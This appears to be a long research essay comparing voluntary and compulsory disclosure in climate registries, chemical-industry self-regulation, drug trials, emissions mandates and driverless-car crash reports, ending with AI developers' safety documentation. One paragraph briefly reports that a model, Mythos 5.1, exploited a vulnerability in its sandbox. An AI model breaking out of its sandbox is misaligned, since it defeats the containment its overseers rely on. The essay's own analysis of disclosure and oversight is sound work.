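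Membership was not a sign of falling emissions, but these results do not show that the participants were badly run. Most were large utilities facing growing demand, and a utility that generates more electricity usually burns more fuel. Kim and Lyon found that joining had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of output.

The utilities that did not report had good results they could have published. Many were small, growing slowly or shrinking, so they had fewer dealings with regulators and less use for a green reputation. A company's need for goodwill seems to have mattered more in the registry than its results, which largely determine whether a company publishes in theories of disclosure. The companies that needed goodwill most were the ones whose emissions were growing.

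The effect of environmental campaigners on membership is less clear. In the 2007 account, participants clustered in states where environmental groups had many members, but the published paper found that pressure from such groups made a utility less likely to join. Kim and Lyon suggest that the groups saw the registry as greenwash, publicity that makes a company look greener than it is.

The 2014 paper followed 54 participating utilities from 1995 to 2003. Many overstated their emission reductions, many understated them, and a good number reported them fairly accurately. Growing utilities tended to overstate, while utilities in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition tended to understate, especially when profits were low. Kim and Lyon suggest the understatement occurred because investors might see emission cuts as an unnecessary expense. Outside scrutiny reduced overstatement.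 A 1% increase in growth raised overstatement by an estimated 63% in a state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, and by 23% in a state with average membership.

This suggests that a company's statements depend on which audience it is worried about at the time. A reader who assumed that every voluntary report was flattering would have misread a substantial share of these utilities' reports.

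The registry also did little to reduce emissions. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2008), in *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, used confidential census data to compare manufacturers that joined with similar ones that did not. They had no direct emissions data, so they used spending on fuel and electricity instead. Joining had no detectable effect on fuel costs. It may have cut electricity costs by 4–8% for at least three years, a small benefit. NRDC, an environmental advocacy group, calculated that the whole electricity industry's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 1999. Yet by 1999 a hundred power companies were reporting "reductions" from more than 450 projects.

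After criticism, the department revised its rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures. It suspended the registry in 2011 for lack of money, so nobody learned whether the tighter rules would have produced more informative reports.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main American trade body, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. It asked companies to adopt good management practices, whereas the registry collected figures. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

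Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained more than 100 practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not say by how much. Members graded their own progress, and the association did not require outside verification. When King and Lenox published their evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

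King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of factories' toxic emissions. It covered both members and non-members and included three years from before the programme began. Their sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much each facility would be expected to emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

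Companies were more likely to be members if their facilities emitted more than expected, if they operated in dirtier branches of the industry, or if they were larger or had well-known names. Bad publicity could hurt such companies most, and membership gave them some protection, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", because outsiders could not easily tell diligent members from idle ones.

Membership did not make companies improve faster. Compared with the late 1980s, the annual rate of improvement in toxic emissions after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies outside it, in which case most of its benefit came from non-members cutting their emissions.

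The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down. Members improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry, but the difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the period, so that check relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and therefore looked dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members were still improving, even if more slowly.

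The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative responded to the research that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. King and Lenox's results therefore describe the earlier version, which relied on members' word.

### The 33/50 programme

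The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and no penalty for dropping out. It offered publicity, certificates and technical information. By the agency's own account, releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

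There are good reasons to doubt that the programme caused all of this. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that the baseline was set three years before the programme began, so companies could take credit for cuts they had already made. More than a quarter of the reduction between 1988 and 1995 happened before the programme could have had much effect. An international treaty was also already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of these two made up about 14% of the original total and fell by 86%, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. On those figures, the two chemicals accounted for roughly a quarter of the total cut.

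Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused any of the rest. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participation reduced releases in the chemical industry. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) call Khanna and Damon's study "probably the gold standard in the field" because it modelled the decision to join and the result together. But Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, a different economist, argued in 2007 that the effect vanished once they allowed for earlier cuts and the general downward trend. Abdoul Sam and Robert Innes also allowed for trends and still found an effect.

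One difficulty was that these studies counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its facilities had joined. In Bi and Khanna's data, 1,033 of the participating companies' 5,832 facilities had joined. Two later studies looked at whether each facility had joined and still reached opposite conclusions.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, comparing the facilities that had signed up with those that had not. Facilities with larger emissions were more likely to sign up, but signing up was not associated with any further decline. In the published version of *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna found that releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities, though the effect looked weaker in company-level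 data.

The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Bi and Khanna also compared participants with facilities owned by companies that never joined. If the companies that joined were already cleaning up all their facilities, this comparison could overstate the programme's effect, although Bi and Khanna used statistical methods intended to prevent that. Vidovic and Khanna avoided the problem by comparing facilities within participating companies. But if joining led a company to cut pollution at every facility, including those that never signed up, their method would miss the effect.

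The dispute is about what membership caused. Whether members polluted less is an easier question to answer, and the federal register is more useful for it than the membership list. Joining 33/50 did not commit a company to any particular level of emissions, so a reader could not judge from the list alone how clean any member was.

### Do better or worse performers disclose more?

Studies of companies' environmental reports disagree in a similar way. In 2002 Dennis Patten compared the toxic releases of 131 American companies, adjusted for size, with what they wrote about the environment in their annual reports. The companies with higher releases disclosed more. In 2008 Peter Clarkson and colleagues studied 191 companies in five highly polluting industries and found that the cleaner companies disclosed more.

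The two studies measured different kinds of disclosure. Patten measured how much environmental material the annual reports contained. Any company can write about its policies and good intentions, and one that has attracted public criticism has more reason to do so. Clarkson and colleagues scored stand-alone environmental reports and company websites. They gave most weight to "hard" information, such as emissions figures, which a heavily polluting company cannot easily imitate, and treated statements of vision and commitment as "soft".

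Both findings could be right, since poor performers may talk more while good performers provide more numbers. Disclosure theory would predict this pattern if only the numbers are credible. The studies also covered different years and industries, so the type of disclosure may not explain the whole difference between their findings. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (Kim and Cheng, 2024) argues that when poor performers choose what to reveal, they consider whether information is financially material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions, as well as whether it is flattering.

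A report's length is therefore a poor guide to performance, and a longer report can even be a sign of worse performance. The share of the report made up of checkable figures is more useful, provided the figures cover what matters.

### Selective figures and forgotten targets

Companies can disclose many figures and still leave out the important ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries. They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators that each company disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. If one of a company's ten indicators accounts for 80% of its damage and the company reports only the other nine, it has disclosed 90% of its indicators but only 20% of its damage.

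Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively in this way, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This fits the finding that utilities exaggerated less in states with more Sierra Club members. Activists and regulators watch the worst polluters most closely, so those companies run a greater risk if they hide something.

Scrutiny does not always have this effect. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) studied 480 public controversies over companies' effects on the climate between 2012 and 2021. In the four years after a controversy, companies reported lower emissions than a statistical model estimated. The gap was larger where companies had more discretion over reporting and where the backlash had been stronger. More companies hired outside firms to check their figures, but this did not by itself reduce the under-reporting. Some of the gap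 could be error in the model's estimates, but error alone would not obviously explain why the gap appeared after a controversy. Scrutiny probably makes reports more honest only when somebody can tell whether the figures are right.

Satellite and sensor data have begun to make such checks possible. *Emissions Dissonance* (2025) compared 279 companies' reports of their direct emissions with independent estimates from Climate TRACE, which tracks emissions from individual sites. It found that 75 of the companies reported at least 20% less than the independent estimate. Among those 75, the typical shortfall was about two and a half times the amount reported. More than a quarter of the reported figures therefore appear to be far too low, even though all the companies used an established unit.

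Which emissions a report covers can matter as much as its accuracy. When a utility sells a coal-fired power station, for example, its own emissions fall even if the station keeps running. Storrow (2021), in *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts*, introduces how utilities inflate their reductions with the example of the Gavin plant in Ohio, which American Electric Power sold in 2017. In 2021 Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll examined how 56 technology companies reported emissions from their supply chains and the use of their products. They found that the reports omitted about half of the companies' total emissions, because companies left out whole categories, covered others only partly, or gave different figures in different places.

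Companies can also stop reporting on a target without saying whether they met it. In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% missed them, and the other 31% dropped the target from their reporting without stating an outcome. The companies had received better press coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced their targets. The researchers found no significant penalty in the press, the ratings or the stock market for those that missed them, and the media reported on only three of the misses.

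Among companies that reported an outcome, the success rate was 87%. If all the targets with no reported outcome were missed, the true rate was about 60%. The gap arose without any false statements, because companies that announced targets did not have to report whether they met them.

### Companies that reported their own violations

Voluntary reports can also be good evidence. Under its audit policy, the EPA reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations of environmental law, report them promptly and correct them. A company that uses the policy admits to the EPA that it broke the law and promises to keep checking its operations.

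In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that regulators under the policy treated a self-report as a sign that a facility was policing itself well, and shifted inspections to other facilities. The regulators appear to have been right, because facilities that reported their own violations went on to improve their legal compliance and environmental performance.

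The number of admitted violations was misleading on its own, because admissions were evidence that these facilities had looked for problems, and a facility that reported none might not have looked. Not every admission was reassuring, since a company could admit to something minor to attract fewer inspections, and a facility that expected an inspection soon had more reason to come forward. But the policy required companies to fix what they reported, and officials who doubted a report could visit the site.

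### Why some schemes told readers more

A bad performer could join the registry by choosing a favourable project to report, or join Responsible Care by adopting its code without changing much, and still receive the same public credit as a company that had made a serious effort. Reporting a violation under the audit policy was harder to do for show, because a company had to give a regulator specific, unfavourable information and then act on it. The hard figures that Clarkson and colleagues studied are also harder to use for show than statements of commitment, because a dirty company would have to publish bad numbers or false ones.

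Informative reporting also needs someone to check it. The utilities' fuel returns existed throughout the registry's life, but the contradiction between rising emissions and reported cuts drew little notice until researchers compared the two datasets. King and Lenox conclude that industry schemes may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the members and know enough to judge them. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

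Some of these findings apply to AI. A developer that chooses which version of a model to test and which results to report has much the same freedom as a utility choosing its projects and baseline. A safety framework that lists processes without specifying a level of risk resembles the Responsible Care codes. Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox is closer to a company reporting its own violation, and such an admission generally deserves more credit than another passed test. However, readers of a system card cannot inspect the developer the way the agency that received self-reports under the audit policy could inspect a factory.

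The comparison fails mainly because AI safety has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne from one power station warms the climate as much as a tonne from another, so Kim and Lyon could add up a utility's emissions and compare the total with its claims. Marquis and colleagues could weight each indicator by the damage it represented, but there are no accepted weights for judging whether the tests missing from a system card matter more than the published ones.

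An AI test result is less stable than an emissions figure. Coal of a given type releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, but a model's score can change with its safeguards, the tools it can use and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. Two developers could therefore run a test with the same name and get results that readers cannot properly compare.

An agreed unit also makes it easier to study companies that publish nothing. *Corporate Omissions* (2026) estimates their emissions from those of companies that disclose, then adjusts the estimates because a company's emissions may affect its decision to disclose. The method requires every company to have the same kind of quantity, so a researcher applying it to AI systems would first have to decide which quantity to estimate.

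Responsible Care's members tended to be the worst performers, but the same may not be true of AI developers that publish safety evidence. The largest developers resemble the companies that joined environmental schemes in being well known and having much to lose from regulation, and their models may be more dangerous because they are more capable. But testing those models takes skill and money, so a developer that publishes detailed tests may be both riskier and more careful than one that publishes nothing. King and Lenox could separate a factory's performance from its size and type of product because they had data on thousands of factories. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, too few for a similar adjustment even if the measurements existed.

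## How much did the evidence change in other fields when reporting became compulsory?

Outsiders can measure selection directly when someone holds the complete set of results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has held such a set for decades, because companies seeking approval for a new medicine must give it the results of their failed trials as well as their successful ones. More recent rules require medical researchers, factories, listed companies and makers of driverless cars to report information that they could once withhold.

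### Antidepressants in journals and in the regulator's files

Before a drug company runs a trial to support an FDA application, it must register the trial with the agency and state the main outcome and method of analysis. It later submits the results and raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The company therefore cannot hide a trial that went badly from the FDA or switch to an outcome that went better. But doctors mostly read journals, where companies had much more freedom over what they reported.

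*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of trials for 12 approved antidepressants. The reviews for the eight older drugs came from freedom of information requests, and those for the other four were on the agency's website. They covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues searched for an article matching each trial and contacted the manufacturer if they found none.

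| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented the trial as positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. Unpublished trials explain only part of the gap, because the FDA judged only 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) to be positive.

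The other 11 articles made unsuccessful trials look successful. In each trial, the drug had failed on the main outcome set in advance, and the article highlighted a different result that favoured the drug. Nine of the 11 omitted the original main outcome altogether. These articles resemble the firm in the earlier example that runs three tests and publishes one pass.

The journals also overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. Turner and colleagues measured the average difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations. It was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files, 0.37 in the FDA's files on the published trials, and 0.41 in the journals. Missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the overstatement, and the journals' presentation of the published trials for roughly 0.04. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials.

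Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. They also ignored articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted a few published trials as unpublished. The study included only drugs that the FDA approved, so its 74 trials are a selected sample too, and they exclude trials of any drug that a company abandoned after bad results.

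In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 American law then made registration compulsory for many trials and required researchers to post basic results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Half of the 30 trials were positive, as before, and journals published all 15 of these. They accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with 11% of the unsuccessful trials of the older drugs.

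Of the other eight unsuccessful trials, six were never published. One article pooled the remaining two and emphasised a positive result, which it reached by changing how it handled patients who dropped out. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

All eight of these trials concerned two of the four drugs, so the improvement may partly reflect the practices of a few companies. Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to attribute much of the improvement to the new rules, but they accept that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to a substantial improvement anyway.

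### Heart disease trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

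Registration makes researchers name their main outcome before they publish. Without it, they can measure many outcomes and present whichever looks best as the main one. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and each of ten independent outcomes has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 22%.

Kaplan and Irvin found evidence that the freedom to choose the main outcome had affected the results of earlier trials. Twelve of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers could have called that measure the main one, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

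Three other explanations for the drop seem unlikely. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the drop probably wasn't caused by a move to the harder test of comparing new treatments with effective old ones. Journals' preference for positive results cannot easily explain a shift towards failures, and most trials of this size are published whatever they find. Industry involvement is also an unlikely cause, since 23 of the 25 later trials received money or medicines from industry, which would be expected to produce more positive results.

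Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that routine heart care had improved so much that new treatments added less benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials.

The kind of outcome measured also changed, but this does not explain the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted such events, about half of the early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

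Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registration is very unlikely to have affected their original design, though it could have limited what researchers reported. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%, which probably overstates the effect of registration.

### Do researchers obey the law?

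A legal duty to post results completes the record only if people comply, and many do not. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov under the American law. They reported in 2020 that 41% had posted results by the one-year deadline and 64% had posted them at all. Turner and colleagues blame lax enforcement, noting that more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected when they wrote. They add that many journals that require advance registration still publish trials registered late or never.

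Even a poorly enforced registry is useful because it shows readers what is missing. If a registered trial has no results two years after it ended, anyone can see the gap and ask about it.

### Emissions reporting in Britain and the United States

Compulsory reporting can also change the behaviour companies must report. Since 2013, Britain has required listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, both their own and those from the energy they buy.

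In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied 24 of these companies and about a hundred listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018. To cancel out any trend affecting all of Europe, they compared the change in the British companies' own emissions after the law with the change elsewhere over the same period. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others.

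The size of the cut is surprising because the law made so little new information public. A public European register already listed emissions from each large industrial site, and more than two-thirds of the British companies gave figures to a voluntary scheme, the Carbon Disclosure Project. The law mainly saved readers the work of adding up the sites. Downar and colleagues took their figures from the register, where independent verifiers checked the data in the same way before and after 2013, so the cut is unlikely to result from a change in how companies reported.

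The register excludes sites outside Europe, so the study would have missed any emissions that a company moved there. A company could also have reduced its own emissions by closing an on-site generator and buying electricity. Downar and colleagues left out power stations because a separate British carbon charge began in 2013. The law that made emissions reporting compulsory also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which might have had some effect. It did not require figures for suppliers' emissions, an omission that *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* examines.

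The estimate also changed between drafts, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. An earlier version of *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates* estimated that emissions fell by 14–18% and found that production costs rose by 9%, while sales rose almost enough to compensate. The published version found no significant change in costs, sales or profit margins.

In the United States, large industrial sites began measuring their greenhouse gases in 2010 and reporting them to the EPA, but the agency did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of measurement from the effect of publication. After publication, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to similar Canadian sites, which already had to disclose theirs. Tomar found no significant cut while the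 American sites were only measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA, although that comparison relied on estimates of their emissions before 2010.

Tomar attributes the cuts in emissions to managers learning from one another's figures. Differences in emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31%, and a site's carbon intensity relative to its competitors predicted how much it cut. Companies may also have worried about future climate laws, since the cuts were larger at sites whose senators favoured action on climate change.

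American sites certify their own reports. The EPA checks them electronically and can impose fines, but it had taken no enforcement action under the programme when Tomar wrote, so part of the apparent cut could be under-reporting. However, the American companies increased their capital spending, and Downar and colleagues found a similar cut in Britain using verified figures. Both findings suggest that much of the cut was real.

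### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest of these cases to AI safety testing. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Its guidance suggested 12 topics, including cybersecurity and how a car should bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. The assessments did not need the agency's approval, and a developer could describe its safety procedures at length without disclosing how often its cars crashed.

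In June 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* required the manufacturers and operators it named to report crashes. The order covers automated systems that do the driving and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A Level 2 system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot exclude a crash because the system switched itself off just before impact.

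The order produced a list of crashes that no self-assessment had supplied, but the counts are easy to misread. In the first batch, which NHTSA published in 2022, Teslas accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes. Tesla had many cars on the road with driver assistance, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers relied on customers to report crashes. A company that detects more of its crashes will report more and look more dangerous, even if its cars are no worse.

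The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of a company with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but a reader who sees only the crash reports would think the first company was doing worse. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, so a crash rate based on compulsory reports may still depend on a voluntary disclosure. Comparing rates can also mislead when one company's cars drive mainly in cities and another's on motorways.

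Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a crash report as confidential, including the description of what happened. Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) describe three fatal American crashes in which one of Tesla's driver assistance systems was reportedly on, and question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. A redacted report still adds to the crash count, but it may not help readers judge whether the system was at fault.

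A report can also mislead by omission. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. In 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting some reports months after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection.

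Changes to the rules make it harder to follow trends. According to a Department of Transportation filing, a third amended version of the crash-reporting order took effect on 16 June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and it no longer required them to report Level 2 crashes that had been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reported Level 2 crashes after that date might therefore be due to the rule change rather than safer cars.

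Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government was also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules describes repeatable tests of driving ability and measures for tracking safety outcomes. Common tests would let readers compare companies on the same task, which neither the self-assessments nor the crash reports allow.

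### What compulsion fixed and what it cost

Compulsory reporting reduced missing results most when an outsider knew about a test before anyone knew its outcome. The FDA could notice if a registered trial went unreported. NHTSA often relies on a company to tell it that a crash happened, so it can't always distinguish an unreported crash from no crash. An AI disclosure law that required a report but no advance list of tests would still let companies hide tests.

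Rules were less effective against misleading descriptions, because someone has to compare what a company publishes with a fuller record to detect them. Turner and colleagues made this comparison for antidepressants years after many of the articles had appeared. Compulsory reporting also didn't settle which figures matter. British companies could comply without counting their suppliers' emissions, and car companies can comply without reporting their mileage.

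The direct costs of reporting seem modest for large companies. Continuous monitoring, the most demanding method in the American emissions programme, had a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000, and smaller sources could use simpler calculations. Hundreds of manufacturers nevertheless wrote to the EPA before the programme began, mostly to object that the requirements were excessive or would reveal commercial secrets. Theories of disclosure also predict that compulsory disclosure discourages companies from looking for problems, but these studies did not measure that effect.

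Disagreement over costs and benefits can end a mandate. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw most of the emissions programme, partly because it had not used most of the data for its other legal duties. A comment published by Columbia Law School argued that the programme had never been solely for the agency's own decisions, and that the EPA had overstated the savings because state and foreign rules would soon require much of the same information. In February 2026 the agency extended the deadline for companies' 2025 figures. The proposal would keep the reporting requirement for one of 47 industrial categories, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*. If the proposal takes effect, outsiders will again depend largely on what the owners of sites in the other 46 categories choose to publish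 or what other rules require.

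## Which AI developers publish safety evidence, and which stay silent?

No regulator has a complete record of AI developers' safety tests like the one the FDA has for drug trials, so researchers have scored what the companies publish against fixed lists of questions. The developers of the most capable models generally publish more about safety than other AI companies. But a company's rank can vary widely between lists, and a low score may mean only that the company did not describe its safety practices.

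### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

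In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

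OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, and the average was just above 50%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%. The seven companies that signed first scored 69%, compared with less than 45% for the eight that signed that September. The later group still had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

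Companies were most likely to document things that also help sell a product. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every area of risk named in the commitment, and only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. OpenAI led the scoring but lost a point for not reporting its model's limitations.

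A company's score on this scale depends on both whether it kept its promises and whether it published evidence of keeping them. A company that kept every promise but documented half of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept half of its promises and documented all of those. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything.

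The 17% for model weights is weak evidence that companies protect their weights badly, because a company may prefer not to tell thieves how it guards a model, and some signatories mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues answer that each weight-security indicator was documented by at least one company. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft described their access controls, and Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme. Other companies could probably have published as much without helping an attacker.

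The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models and the commitment did not apply. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Who answers when somebody asks?

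The companies that did best against the White House commitments were only average in a broader comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, including non-safety matters such as training data, computing power and environmental impact. IBM scored 95, but only 53% on the White House commitments. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index scored near the middle. The index suggests that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from being highly transparent.

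Who a company sells to seems to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the rest on "upstream" matters, meaning how a developer builds a model. This may be because a business customer such as a bank can refuse to buy a model until it has seen the documentation, while few people who use a chatbot at home would think to ask for it.

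The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index also changed some of its indicators, added companies including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and received fewer answers, so the drop does not measure how much the same companies' openness changed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The index team had to write the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

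Submitting a report can raise a company's score substantially. In the 2024 round, developers disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of the six companies that submitted nothing in 2025 had gained that many points by reporting, the average score would have been almost 8 points higher, making up a little under half of the fall. This estimate is rough, because the six might have had less to reveal, but it shows that a score can be low partly because the company didn't report its practices.

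Anthropic is one of the six, but its system cards run to hundreds of pages, so one refusal doesn't mean a company is silent in general. A company can publish a great deal about dangerous capabilities while disclosing little about its training data.

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, relies on companies' own accounts of their practices. It produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. The first 19 organisations to report included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese technology and telecommunications companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. The OECD does not verify the answers, so readers learn only what each participant chose to say about its risk management. There is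 also no fixed list of organisations that ought to report, so readers can't calculate what share of them did, or what share of the industry has any risk management.

### Late and missing system cards

Developers sometimes publish safety documentation weeks after a release. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. It published the system card on 25 February, when it opened the tool to more subscribers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already tested the model for safety.

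OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August. During those six weeks, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results.

People speaking for Google and xAI had said that the tests existed, so the companies could not claim to have no evidence. The delays may have been innocent, since writing a long document takes time, but people were using the models while the test results were still unpublished.

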